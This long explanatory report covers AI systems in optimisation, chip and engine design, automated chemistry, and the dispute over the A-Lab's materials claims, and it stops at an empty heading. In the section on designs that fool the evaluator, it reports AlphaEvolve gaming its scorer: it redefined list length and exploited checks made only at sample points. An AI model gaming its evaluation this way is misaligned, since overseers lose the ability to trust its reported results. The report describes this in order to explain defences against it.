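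Google was unusually well placed to be the first user of its own tool, AlphaEvolve. It had records of past workloads, a simulator of its data centres, chips on which to time programs, and the authority to put a result into use. Small improvements are also worth more at Google's scale. Recovering 0.7% of a fleet of a million machines is equivalent to adding 7,000 machines, while a firm with 100 machines would gain less than one. AlphaEvolve also shortened the training of the Gemini models it runs on, though a 1% saving is too small to speed up AI development much by itself. Outsiders can check the 48 multiplications, but for the data-centre figure they have to rely on Google, which now sells the tool.

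### From Google's data centres to other firms

A year later, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to help design its AI chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). It had also cut by 20% the extra data that Google's Spanner database writes to storage. In two days it improved the rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months.

One of the newer results concerns electricity grids, whose operators must decide how much each power station should produce without overloading any line. Google had trained a neural network to propose answers, and AlphaEvolve raised the share of cases in which the network found one that met all the grid's limits from 14% to over 88%. An operator would still need another method for the remaining cases.

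In July 2026 Google made AlphaEvolve available to all its cloud customers. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) reports results from early users. FM Logistic improved its already heavily optimized warehouse routes by 10.4%, which saves staff more than 15,000 kilometres of travel a year. The payments company Klarna doubled the speed of a large training process after AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks. Schrödinger, which makes software for drug and materials research, sped up a kind of molecular simulation about fourfold.

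Google chose these testimonials, and none of them describes a failure, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve helps. Most of the figures are for software, which a firm can score by run time or forecasting error. The chipmaker Infineon called its first experiments very positive but gave no figure.

Google has also extended the approach to designs that nobody can test yet. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Kohli, 2026) describes teams of AI agents that write programs for future quantum computers. Ordinary computers can simulate only small or restricted cases of these programs, so test scores would be weak evidence about the full version. The agents instead have to prove in Lean that each program meets its specification and uses the computing resources they claim.

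One of their programs calculates a basic mathematical function, the arcsine, 290 times more efficiently than the earlier version. Another, for simulating nuclear fusion, uses about one-eleventh of the computing resources of its baseline and needs 4,338 error-corrected quantum bits instead of 5,650, as 凤凰网's *谷歌Gemini 4智能体优化量子算法* (2026) reports. Today's quantum processors are too small to run such programs in full, so the improvements lower the requirements for a future machine. Researchers chose the directions, wrote the specifications and supervised the agents. As with OpenAI's Yang–Mills theorem, people still have to check that each specification matches what they meant.

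A newer Google system applies teams of agents to open problems in mathematics, chemistry and software. Google Research's *Advancing science & engineering with Antigravity's /teamwork*, published in November 2026, describes all this work as a collaboration with human experts.

### Writing the objective

An engineer who uses AlphaEvolve writes less of the design and spends more time defining what a good design is. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. The mathematicians rarely got the objective right the first time. They usually began with short runs, looked at the results, and rewrote the problem before starting a run that lasted several days.

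One mathematician wanted to slice every edge of a geometric object with as few flat cuts as possible. Scoring designs by the number of cuts didn't help guide the search, because a design with six cuts got the same score whether it was close to working with five or nowhere near. The mathematician suggested partial scores, such as 5.1 for a design that almost worked with five, but warned against simply rewarding designs that sliced most of the edges, because slicing 99% of them is a very different problem from slicing them all. The AlphaEvolve team proposed a large penalty for each missed edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete designs while still favouring complete ones.

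Sometimes the objective depends on business priorities rather than mathematics. Coolblue, an online retailer, used AlphaEvolve to improve its sales forecasts by over 5%. If a shop will sell 100 washing machines, forecasts of 90 and 110 are equally inaccurate, but the forecast of 90 leaves ten customers without a machine. Coolblue therefore added a strict penalty for forecasts that were too low. If the penalty tripled the error, for example, 90 would count as 30 off and 110 as 10 off. Someone has to choose that multiplier based on what a lost sale costs compared with an unsold machine.

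A requirement can also be absolute. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to software that calculates with encrypted data. The system doesn't return a program to the database if it gives wrong answers, however fast it is.

### Designs that fool the evaluator

One user in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve had invented a new kind of list and "updated the meaning of length" for it. An evaluator that checked the length of such a list would get whatever number the submitted code returned. The evaluator relied on that number, so its result could be wrong even though AlphaEvolve couldn't edit the evaluator. Copying the items into an ordinary list and counting them would have closed this loophole.

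Such exploits were common. Google gave the mathematicians a second AI agent that looked for known loopholes before each experiment. It caught many, but new ones still appeared during the runs. One participant said that when a search seemed to be doing well, it was often cheating. The mathematicians found these cases by looking at the designs, often as pictures, because a program could be more than 1,000 lines long.

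*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) reports that evaluators are also vulnerable when they check a requirement only at certain points. Suppose a curve must never go below zero, and the evaluator checks it only at whole numbers. The curve −sin²(π*x*) passes every check because it is zero at each whole number, but it drops to −1 halfway between them. A search for a light bracket could similarly put the weakest part of the metal between the points where a program calculates the stress.

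A separate final check makes it harder for a design to succeed by exploiting the details of one evaluator. *AIChipBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that design AI chips, lets an agent use some tests to find its mistakes but judges the finished design on others that the agent has never seen. *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), which concerns how fast computers could multiply very large matrices in theory, searches with ordinary rounded arithmetic and then recalculates the best result with exact fractions. Neither method reveals a requirement that everyone forgot to include.

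A person still approves the result of an automated search. AlphaEvolve sped up JetBrains' programming tools by 15 to 20%, but Dmitrii Batkovich, the company's engineering director, told Google that engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision". When AlphaEvolve rewrote part of another program used in AI models, Google's evaluator compared the new code with the original on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that it was correct for every possible input.

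### Chips and rocket engines

In November 2026 a startup announced Frostbite, a new type of computer processor that AI agents had designed. Downing (2026), in *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*, reports that it did 4.59 times as much work per watt as an in-order core, a simple processor that runs instructions in the order they are written. On the 15 test programs without AI tuning, the figure was 3.83. This lower figure is probably a better guide to how Frostbite would handle software that nobody has specially prepared for it.

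All these measurements came before anyone had manufactured the chip. Agents can now prepare some designs for manufacture too. In *The Era of Vibe Tapeout* (2026), general-purpose coding agents took three circuits, including one that turns analogue signals into digital numbers, from a written specification to a finished layout. The agents needed only a few human prompts and a day or two of computing. Programs confirmed that each layout followed the factory's rules and matched the circuit diagram. They also estimated the effect of unwanted electrical interactions between wires, and tiny errors in those estimates can decide whether a real chip works.

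No program could score everything a processor like Frostbite needs. Engineers have to manufacture chips to learn how many work and how they behave after years of heat. A new type of processor also needs programmers willing to adapt their software to it, which work per watt doesn't measure.

Agents also fail at much of the chip design work that programs can score. The best agent, running on Anthropic's Fable 5.1, scored 16.6% on a deliberately difficult test that Nvidia and the startup ChipAgents released in October 2026, according to The Information's *Nvidia and ChipAgents Launch Evaluation For AI-Powered Chip Design*.

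The problem with simulation in the wing example also arises in mechanical engineering. *TurboAgent* (2026) describes agents that design turbine and compressor blades. The designs came within about 8% of their targets in detailed simulations of airflow and stress. The paper calls this "physical validation", but engineers normally use "validation" to mean comparison with measurements, and a blade that does well in simulation can still fail in a machine.

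3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 Tests AI-Generated 20 kN Methalox Rocket Engines* reports that LEAP 71, an engineering company in Dubai, fired two engines, each with about two tonnes of thrust, less than three weeks after setting their specifications. The company's software, Noyron, generated both designs without direct human input, using physics and engineering knowledge that people built into it rather than a language model's proposals and an evaluator's scores.

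The firings showed that the engines ignite and produce thrust, which a simulation can't guarantee. A launch company would also want to know how many firings an engine survives and whether the next copy performs like the first. It would have to build and fire more engines to find out.

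## Two chemistry projects run mostly by AI

No program reliably predicts how much product an untried reaction will give, so an automated search for new chemistry needs a laboratory to test its candidates. Molecule.one, a Polish company founded in 2018, runs such a laboratory near Warsaw. Its robots carry out thousands of tiny reactions a week, most of them planned by an AI agent called Maria. In 2026 the company connected Maria to two leading language models, first OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and then Google's Gemini 4, to see whether the combination could find new chemistry that working chemists would want.

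### A reaction that often fails

Many medicines contain bonds between carbon and nitrogen, and chemists often make these bonds with a reaction called Chan–Lam coupling. One ingredient is a boronic acid, in which a boron group sits on the carbon atom that will form the new bond. The other ingredient has a nitrogen atom with at least one hydrogen attached. A copper catalyst binds both ingredients, joins the carbon to the nitrogen and releases the product. The copper can't start another cycle until an oxidant, usually oxygen from the air, restores it to its active form.

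The reaction needs only cheap copper and mild conditions. But oxidation can also break the bond between carbon and boron, which turns the boronic acid into a phenol. The phenol then uses up more boronic acid by reacting with it. In *TEMPO Improves Generality and Decreases Oxidative Deboronation in Chan–Lam Couplings*, the preprint on the first project, Rzymkowski, Zhang and colleagues write that chemists usually compensate by using 1.5 to 3 molecules of boronic acid for each molecule of the other ingredient.

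Primary sulfonamides are especially difficult reaction partners. They have an NH₂ group attached to a sulfur atom that also carries two oxygen atoms. The sulfur group pulls electrons away from the nitrogen, which makes the nitrogen slow to form new bonds. The nitrogen also has two hydrogens, so two carbon groups can attach where the chemist wanted one. The products with one added group are common in medicines. A team that included Strambeanu, Leonard and Doyle (2025) had already studied the problem with automated experiments and found that results depend heavily on the ingredients used.

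### How GPT-5.4 came to test TEMPO

OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (2026) describes a project to improve any one of several important types of reaction. In their prompts, scientists asked whether some general strategy could improve a given type. GPT-5.4 produced thousands of proposals and ranked them by criteria such as novelty and practicality. Chemists read the few highest-ranked proposals and chose four to test in the laboratory.

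OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal* summarizes the three phases that led to the successful proposal. GPT-5.4 began by looking for a cleaner solvent for Chan–Lam coupling with ordinary amines, which are simpler nitrogen compounds. It set sulfonamides aside because it predicted that their products would be hard to identify. Later it found that chemists already had good methods for ordinary amines, but that the literature before the 2025 study contained only 19 examples with primary sulfonamides. It also determined that an instrument could use mass to tell a product with one added group from a product with two. It then switched to sulfonamides and planned to test fluoride and boric acid as additives.

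Chemists then told the model to keep the sulfonamides but explore different reaction conditions. It drafted plans using other copper salts, bases and molecules that bind to copper, then chose to compare oxidants. Several drafts included TEMPO, a stable compound that oxidises gently. The model called it "an uncertain mechanistic probe", meaning an uncertain way to learn how the reaction works, and left it out of the final plan for this phase. When the chemists asked for small refinements, GPT-5.4 put TEMPO back and dropped two harsher oxidants that could cause problems in tiny wells.

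GPT-5.4 proposed testing TEMPO but didn't predict how well it would work. Its hypothesis was that air restores copper too slowly when there is at most one copper atom for every 100 sulfonamide molecules. The best recipe needed 20 per 100. In his post *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like*, Stanisław Jastrzębski, who led the project at Molecule.one, writes that the model would probably have dropped TEMPO if it had been limited to fewer experiments. He also finds some of its chemical reasoning unclear or simplistic.

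### Ten thousand reactions of half a drop each

High-throughput screening means running many small reactions side by side and measuring them all in the same way. Maria's robots put 28.6 microlitres of liquid, about half a drop, in each well of their 96-well plates. Eight boronic acids and 12 sulfonamides gave 96 pairs. The first round tested every pair with 53 recipes (5,088 reactions) and compared ten oxidants. The second tested 52 recipes (4,992 reactions), for a total of 10,080 reactions. A chemist running three reactions a day, every day, would need just over nine years to do as many.

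An instrument separated each mixture, measured how much light each component absorbed and determined the mass of its molecules. Software used these measurements to calculate the yield, which is the amount of product as a percentage of the maximum the ingredients could produce. The yields are estimates because the software used predicted values for how strongly each product absorbs light.

| Recipe | Mean yield | Reactions with a yield above 30% |
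|---|---|---|
| First round, no added oxidant | 12.2% | 9.9% |
| First round, one TEMPO molecule per sulfonamide | 19.6% | 26.6% |
| Second round, no added oxidant | 16.6% | 15.6% |
| Second round, two TEMPO molecules per sulfonamide | 25.2% | 37.5% |

In the second round, the share of reactions with yields above 30% corresponds to 36 of the 96 pairs with TEMPO and 15 without it. Extra copper alone helped much less. Most of the other oxidants made no difference or lowered the yield, and the strong ones often destroyed the boronic acid. With TEMPO, however, losses from this side reaction fell from 37.3% to 30.2%. Rzymkowski and colleagues therefore suggest that TEMPO works partly by protecting the boronic acid, but they say that only further experiments can confirm this.

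OpenAI also reports that yields improved for 88% of the boronic acids (7 of 8) and 83% of the sulfonamides (10 of 12). These figures are based on each ingredient's average yield across all its partners, so some individual pairs could still have done worse.

GPT-5.4 reanalysed the first round and proposed the second, which varied the amount of TEMPO and tried related compounds. One of them, 4-hydroxy-TEMPO, worked about as well as TEMPO. The plastics industry already uses it, so it costs much less, and chemists can wash it out of the product with water.

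### Repeating the reactions by hand

Tiny reactions can behave differently from larger ones, so chemists repeated 14 pairs by hand with several hundred times as much material. They chose the first four from pairs that had done relatively well with TEMPO in the screen. For each pair, they compared the TEMPO recipe with an oxidant-free recipe that contained four times as much copper, because those were the copper levels at which each recipe had worked best. TEMPO raised the yield for three of the four pairs, from 10% to 33%, from 27% to 59% and from 36% to 99%. For the fourth, the yield fell from 49% to 42%. The chemists purified the products and confirmed their identity with nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which shows how the atoms in a molecule are connected.

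The other ten pairs were a better test of whether the result applies more widely, because nine of their boronic acids hadn't been in the screen. TEMPO increased the amount of product in eight of the ten. It helped every boronic acid with an electron-poor ring, but only one of the three with electron-rich rings. In the worst case, it cut the amount of product by about three-quarters. In total, TEMPO helped 11 of the 14 pairs and more than doubled the amount of product in eight.

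These differences explain how chemists could have overlooked TEMPO. Patrick Lam, one of the chemists the reaction is named after, tried it with his colleagues in their early work. They tested only a few examples of each kind of ingredient, and TEMPO worked better than oxygen only occasionally, so air became the standard oxidant. A chemist who tried only the pair whose yield fell from 49% to 42% would also have chosen air.

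### How new and how useful the result is

The new finding is that TEMPO helps many primary sulfonamides, which nobody had tested broadly. Rzymkowski and colleagues found only two later studies that had deliberately used TEMPO or its cheaper relative to develop a Chan–Lam method. Piotr Byrski, Molecule.one's chief executive, said in an interview for *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist* (Buntz, 2026) that a thorough literature search and four outside chemists supported the claim of novelty. The preprint acknowledges comments from four chemists, including Lam and Abigail Doyle, whose group did the 2025 study. Another, Tim Cernak of the University of Michigan, praised the mild conditions and the range of ingredients.

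One expert quoted in XYZ.pl's *The race to build the AI scientist* says the choice of TEMPO was as surprising as Move 37, a famous move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo. This comparison is too generous, since Lam had already tried TEMPO, and GPT-5.4 included it as one of several oxidants and did not predict that it would work best. A second expert worries that chemists who depend on such systems could lose the ability to work without them, and that people in a hurry will check the results superficially.

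Byrski told Buntz that drug researchers can use the reaction immediately. That is plausible, because they often need only enough of a compound to test, and a 30% yield may provide it. Whether manufacturers would want it is less clear, although the original aim was to improve large-scale production. The mean yield is only 25%, and the recipe needs two molecules of TEMPO for each molecule of sulfonamide. Byrski says yields at this tiny scale tend to be lower than in larger reactions, and the 99% result at the bench fits that. OpenAI acknowledges that the project doesn't show whether the method works under manufacturing conditions.

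The controls used the same kind of recipe without an oxidant, so they show what TEMPO adds, but not whether the new recipe beats the best published one for each sulfonamide. In the 2025 study, 16 of 22 sulfonamides did best under conditions other than the most general set. The procedures and conditions are public, so independent laboratories can try the recipe. They can't reanalyse the 10,080 reactions, however, because Molecule.one has no plan to release the raw data.

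GPT-5.4's other three proposals have had less scrutiny. In June OpenAI said that experiments had confirmed two and disproved one. But Byrski told XYZ.pl that one of the remaining two still needed a few more data points.

### Removing a nitrogen atom

The second project sought a new way to build molecules. Сизов (2026), in *Нове відкриття в хімії, засноване на штучному інтелекті*, reports that the team asked Gemini 4 and Maria for new ideas. The two systems proposed joining amines to aldehydes and then removing the nitrogen, leaving the two halves joined by a carbon–carbon bond. Removing the nitrogen is an example of skeletal editing, a precise change to a molecule's framework. Amines and aldehydes are both common and varied, so the reaction could produce many different molecules.

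In the first stage, reductive amination, the aldehyde loses its oxygen and bonds to the amine's nitrogen. In the second, a reagent removes that nitrogen, and the carbon atoms on either side bond to each other. For example, benzylamine and benzaldehyde each have a ring with one extra carbon atom attached. They first form dibenzylamine, in which a nitrogen links the two extra carbons. Removing the nitrogen and its hydrogen gives bibenzyl, in which those carbons are joined directly.

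In a one-pot process, both stages happen in the same vessel. This saves the work of purifying the intermediate, but anything left over from the first stage can spoil the second. The first attempt failed because of a clash between ingredients:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2–5 October | Gemini and Maria produced the idea and a detailed plan |
| 12 October | Maria worked out how to run 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plans |
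| 14 October | The robots ran the experiments |
| 20 October | Maria finished analysing the results, which included promising intermediates but almost no products without the nitrogen |
| After 20 October | Chemists found the cause and ran several experiments themselves, and the robots then ran new ones |
| 1 November | The final results showed that the reaction works with a wide range of ingredients |

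Chemists tested the products of the failed round and found that two of the starting ingredients, present in nearly all 384 experiments, were incompatible. Neither the people nor the AI systems had noticed this beforehand. One experiment without one of the two had worked. The chemists told the AI systems to replace that ingredient and adjust other conditions, and 37 of the next 96 experiments worked. In one of the last runs, six of seven experiments worked.

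The laboratory identifies products mainly by their mass. Bibenzyl has a mass of 182 units and dibenzylamine 197, so measuring the mass easily shows whether the nitrogen has gone. NMR can distinguish between two molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements, which mass alone can't do. *Google DeepMind and Molecule.one develop new chemical process with AI*, a report on the trade site Chemeurope, lists NMR among the project's keywords.

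Chemists had already joined amines and aldehydes this way. Holovach, Melnykov and colleagues (2023), in *C–C Coupling through Nitrogen Deletion*, used the same two stages to make 25 compounds. They estimated that their approach could reach almost 600,000 compounds, few of which appear in existing databases. The advance in 2026 appears to be the one-pot process, which Molecule.one's *Chemistry AI for Autonomous Discovery* also emphasizes. According to the Chemeurope report, most of the new products have no exact match in two large commercial catalogues. That makes them unusual, but it doesn't show that they would make good medicines. Molecule.one announced the result only on 30 November, so other chemists have had little time to test it.

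### What people did, and what "near-autonomous" means

People intervened at almost every stage of both projects:

| Stage | Project with GPT-5.4 | Project with Gemini 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the task | Wrote the prompts for generating and grading ideas | Suggested looking at promising new reagents and asked for a one-pot process |
| Choosing ideas | Reviewed short lists after each phase and picked four proposals to test | No selection reported |
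| Redirecting the AI | Told it to keep the sulfonamides and vary the conditions, then to refine the details | Told it to replace an ingredient and adjust other conditions |
| Correcting plans | Ruled out a solvent that might react with the strong oxidants, and made smaller corrections | Adjusted the plans for the 384 experiments |
| Laboratory work | Approved the experiments and prepared reagents and supplies | Ran several experiments by hand between automated rounds |
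| Finding the cause of a failure | None reported | Tested the failed products and identified the incompatible ingredients |
| Checking and reporting | Repeated 14 pairs, confirmed products, searched for earlier work and wrote the paper | Found errors in the AI's reading of papers it had cited |

OpenAI calls the first project near-autonomous because chemists still made important decisions, and says that human judgement "remained essential". But Byrski told XYZ.pl that the language model and the laboratory had worked together "without a critical role for humans". The record supports OpenAI's description better. GPT-5.4 was planning to test fluoride and boric acid until chemists told it to explore other conditions. It might have tested oxidants anyway, but nobody ran the same search without the chemists' instructions.

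The second project is clearer evidence, because people worked out the fault shared by nearly all of the 384 experiments the AI systems had planned. Without that diagnosis, a second automated round could have repeated the mistake. In both projects, the AI systems and robots did most of the planning, mixing and measuring, so "near-autonomous" describes the amount of work fairly well. But the term is misleading about the decisions, because a single instruction from a chemist could change what thousands of reactions tested.

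The Gemini project also took less time, 31 days compared with three months. The two projects had different goals, and the first included two large screens, so the comparison doesn't show that newer models need less help.

### Why the laboratory set the pace

Gemini and Maria took three days to produce the idea and the detailed plan. If they had done this instantly, the project would have taken 28 days instead of 31, making it only 1.1 times as fast. Even if all six days between running the first experiments and finishing the analysis were computing time, removing those too would leave 22 days. A better plan would have helped more than faster planning, because noticing the incompatible ingredients in advance would have saved most of a round of experiments and the work of diagnosing its failure.

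The robots' speed wasn't the main limit in the first project either. Molecule.one's *Research Partnerships* gives the laboratory's capacity as 12,000 experiments a week, enough to run all 10,080 reactions in about six days. The project ran from 4 March to 4 June because people also had to choose proposals, obtain and prepare chemicals, interpret each round and repeat reactions by hand. Robot capacity can still limit how many projects run at once. Byrski told XYZ.pl that customer demand was starting to strain the laboratory's capacity, and the company plans to expand the laboratory and open another in the United States.

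The laboratory also limited which experiments were possible. GPT-5.4 had proposed testing 500 pairs of ingredients, but the robots tested 96. Some ingredients dissolved poorly, so the reactions had to be more dilute than a chemist would normally choose. The stock solutions contained a solvent called DMA, so every reaction did too. Two sulfonamides and a boronic acid ran out after the first round and had to be replaced, so the two rounds are not perfectly comparable. GPT-5.4's plans accounted for some of these practical problems, and it rejected ideas that would produce gas, clog the wells or give results that were hard to interpret.

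The model also couldn't have settled the question of TEMPO by reading more, because the published examples were few and inconsistent, and several explanations of how the reaction works were plausible. Molecule.one had a similar problem with its earlier synthesis-planning software. According to XYZ.pl, the available data weren't good enough for the AI models, so in 2022 the company opened its laboratory to produce its own. It has since recorded more than 400,000 reactions, which it uses to train later versions of its models. In October 2026 Molecule.one advertised that Maria predicts the outcomes of reactions up to three times more accurately than GPT-6 Astra. If that is true, the laboratory's data are probably a large part of the reason, since OpenAI has far more computing power.

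Automated screening is easiest when the desired product is a single molecule with a known mass, as it was in both projects, because software can look for that mass in thousands of samples. Identifying a new solid from automated measurements is much more error-prone.

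## Automated materials laboratories and a disputed claim

Most inorganic solids, such as the oxides in batteries and pigments, are repeating lattices of atoms rather than molecules, so software can't identify them by molecular mass. Chemists can often replace some of one element in the lattice with another in any proportion. This makes it hard to tell what a robot has made, which is the subject of the best-known dispute about an automated laboratory.

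The materials scientist Gerbrand Ceder runs the A-Lab at the University of California, Berkeley, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new materials from a list of 58 in 17 days. Chemists had good reason to want such a laboratory, since AI had, according to the review *From prediction to realization*, identified millions of stable structures, while experimenters had made only several hundred.

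### From a calculation to a powder

The corrected version of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a cycle of five steps.

1. **Choose targets.** The team searched the Materials Project, a public database of calculated materials, and compared the results with a similar database from Google DeepMind. The energies come from density functional theory, an approximate way to calculate how electrons behave in a solid. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has less energy. After ruling out radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, compounds with recipes in the team's sources and anything that would react with air, the team had 146 candidates. It chose those with readily available ingredients.
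2. **Propose a recipe.** Software looks for similar materials among 33,343 published recipes. For a magnesium nickel phosphate, the closest match was a barium magnesium phosphate. The software kept two of that recipe's ingredients and replaced barium carbonate with nickel oxide. It averaged the temperatures predicted for five such recipes to get 900 °C.
3. **Mix and heat.** Robots weigh the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, and bake them for four hours.
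4. **Identify the product.** Robots grind the product and put it in an X-ray instrument for eight minutes. A neural network proposes which compounds it contains, and a second program estimates how much of each there is.
5. **Try again.** If the target makes up less than half of the product, the software suggests other ingredients or temperatures.

The last step succeeded in making a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉, after an earlier attempt had failed. The first ingredients formed two intermediate compounds that hardly reacted, because turning into the target would release only 8 thousandths of an electronvolt (8 meV) per atom. A different combination of iron oxide and phosphate formed an intermediate with 77 meV per atom left to release, and the yield reached 75%. But by the corrected count, the published recipes produced 30 of the 36 successes.

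### Reading a crystal from its X-rays

The atoms in a crystal lie in regular layers. When X-rays of wavelength λ strike layers a distance *d* apart, the reflections reinforce one another at an angle θ given by

λ = 2*d* sin θ.

A powder contains tiny crystals pointing in every direction, so the instrument records a peak for each layer spacing. The peaks' positions depend on the size and shape of the repeating unit, and their heights depend on which atoms it contains and where they are.

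To identify a powder, a researcher or program assumes that it contains certain crystals, calculates the pattern they would produce, and adjusts the details until the calculated pattern resembles the measured one. This is called Rietveld refinement. Different structures, or a mixture of familiar compounds, can give nearly the same pattern, so a good match doesn't prove that the assumed crystals are present.

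The A-Lab's refinement program had little training on such problems. It learned from eight patterns, all from samples of one lithium manganese oxide, and the team tested it on three mixtures of two other compounds. The A-Lab then used it on targets that together contained 33 different elements.

### The case against the 41 materials

Chemists at Princeton and University College London examined the 41 materials and two more that the A-Lab's staff had made by reheating samples. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They found at least one of four problems in 35 of the 36 samples that supposedly consisted mostly of the target:

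| Problem | Samples affected | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measurement very badly | 18 | For a barium zirconium tin oxide, known compounds and unreacted ingredients fit better |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one predicted | 8 | Mg₃NiO₄, a magnesium nickel oxide |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are arranged as predicted, and a disordered version is already known | 24 | Five relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used |
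| Somebody had already reported the compound | 3 | MnAgO₂, a silver manganese oxide |

The calcium iron phosphate that the A-Lab had rescued was the only sample without any of these problems. Leeman and colleagues accept that the A-Lab made it, but mineralogists had described the same compound as a natural mineral in 2023. The mineralogists' paper appeared after the A-Lab team had submitted its own, so the prediction was a real success even though the compound was no longer new when the A-Lab paper was published.

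Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they don't claim their fits are definitive. They also say chemists might still make many of the predicted compounds by other routes.

### A missing peak at 21 degrees

Mg₃NiO₄ shows how a predicted compound and a known one can be confused. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide have the same cubic structure as table salt, with metal and oxygen atoms alternating. In the predicted compound, nickel occupies the corners of each cube and magnesium the centres of its faces. In the known material, the two metals occupy those positions at random. Both contain three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom, so measuring the proportions of the elements can't distinguish them.

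An X-ray pattern can. The cube is 4.203 ångströms wide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In the ordered version, a layer whose metal atoms are half nickel alternates with one whose metal atoms are all magnesium, so the arrangement repeats every 4.203 ångströms. For a standard X-ray wavelength of 1.541 ångströms,

sin θ = 1.541 / (2 × 4.203) = 0.183, so θ = 10.6°.

Instruments record twice this angle, so the ordered compound should produce a peak at about 21.1°. In the disordered version, every layer has the same average mixture of metals, so matching layers are half as far apart as in the ordered compound. Reflections from neighbouring layers then cancel at this angle, and there is no peak. The A-Lab's pattern has no peak there either.

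The size of the cube also fits the known material. Its width shrinks from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, roughly in proportion to the nickel content. A width of 4.203 corresponds to about 26% nickel, and the recipe contained 25%. Physicists had described this mixture by 1992.

A chemist would expect disorder here. The database calculations are for absolute zero, but heat favours random arrangements because there are many more of them. The team calculated that the two oxides would release only 11 meV per atom by forming the ordered compound. At 1,000 °C, the standard formula for random mixing gives the disordered version an advantage of about 31 meV per atom. This estimate is rough because it assumes that swapping the metals takes no energy.

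The robots hadn't managed to make Mg₃NiO₄ in either form. People had to regrind the sample and heat it again.

For other targets, the A-Lab's X-ray data can't show whether the material is ordered or disordered. The ordered and disordered versions of MgTi₂NiO₆ produce peaks in the same places and at almost the same heights. For a magnesium copper vanadate, the peak that would distinguish the two versions is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans start at 10°.

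### The reply and the correction

Ceder's group soon conceded that the A-Lab's work fell short of human standards, but still called it "a rapid way to prove that a substance can be made". Leeman and colleagues replied that the data didn't prove the substances could be made.

About two years after the original paper, *Nature* published *Author Correction* by Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues. They explained that by "new" they had meant new to the A-Lab's prediction software, "not necessarily new to science". They reanalysed the patterns by hand, and reviewers checked this work. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. Of the other 40 reported successes, they confirmed 36 and found four inconclusive. The original paper's title now has "inorganic" in place of "novel". A summary line in the PubMed Central copy still gives the original figure of 41 out of 58.

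The corrected supplement also lists earlier research on the 42 remaining compounds, including the two that people had reheated. For 38 of them, Szymanski and colleagues found reports of the same or a closely related material. Only the other four are still candidates for new compounds, and Leeman and colleagues had criticised the X-ray evidence for all of them.

The number of successes therefore depends on what counts as success:

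| Standard | Number that meet it | Whose count |
|---|---|---|
| The sample contains the target, whether its atoms are ordered or disordered | 36 of 57 | Szymanski and colleagues |
| The sample contains the compound as predicted | 3 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |
| The compound was also new to science | 0 of 58 | Leeman and colleagues |

The A-Lab team counts disordered versions because the database can represent only ordered ones. Counting them is reasonable if the question is whether a given combination of elements can form a given kind of crystal. It is less useful to an engineer who chose the compound for its predicted properties, because disorder can change how a material conducts electricity or responds to a magnet.

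The two groups also disagree about the evidence. The A-Lab team says each of the 36 X-ray patterns fits well only if the target is present, but Leeman and colleagues reanalyzed the original data and explained several of the patterns with known compounds. Measuring which elements each crystal contains would help where the rival explanations involve different compositions.

The robots tested 353 recipes in 17 days, or about 21 a day. Leeman and colleagues call the automation impressive, but they warn that a robotic laboratory may be no faster than an ordinary one if people have to do the analysis. If an expert needed an hour to analyze each pattern, 353 patterns would take almost nine 40-hour weeks.

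### What automated laboratories produce now

One solution is to use quick measurements to sort the samples and slower ones to confirm the interesting results. The equipment maker Chemspeed describes a project on metal–organic frameworks, porous crystals in which organic molecules link metal atoms. Researchers sorted the products by comparing their powder patterns with known structures, then confirmed five new frameworks by single-crystal diffraction, which measures one crystal at a time. It locates the atoms much more reliably, but somebody has to grow a suitable crystal first.

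The A-Lab has begun to measure how well its battery materials conduct ions, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026), an article in *Scientific American*. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments. A material that conducts ions well is useful whether or not the compound is new, but researchers still need to know what they made before they can explain or repeat the result.

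A group at the University of Science and Technology of China has gone further towards practical use. According to *AI时代，需要怎样的机器科学家？* (江庆龄, 2026), a report in *China Science Daily*, the group started in 2021 with two mobile robots and 19 workstations. The current system, built with partners, has 110 robots and 196 workstations. Researchers used it to develop a fungicide that contains copper as single atoms to waste less of the metal. Farmers have used the fungicide on 10 million *mu* of land, about 670,000 hectares, and the report puts the losses avoided at about 5 billion yuan.

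The report also says the search took two months instead of more than a thousand years. That comparison means little, because no chemist would have tried every combination by hand. The use on farms is better evidence of a practical result, but the report doesn't compare treated fields with untreated ones or with fields given an ordinary copper fungicide.

Many chemists have nothing like this equipment. One participant at an August symposium noted that some laboratories still keep their records on paper (*What do we truly need to progress AI in Chemistry?*, Hooper, 2026).

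### Repairs from bed

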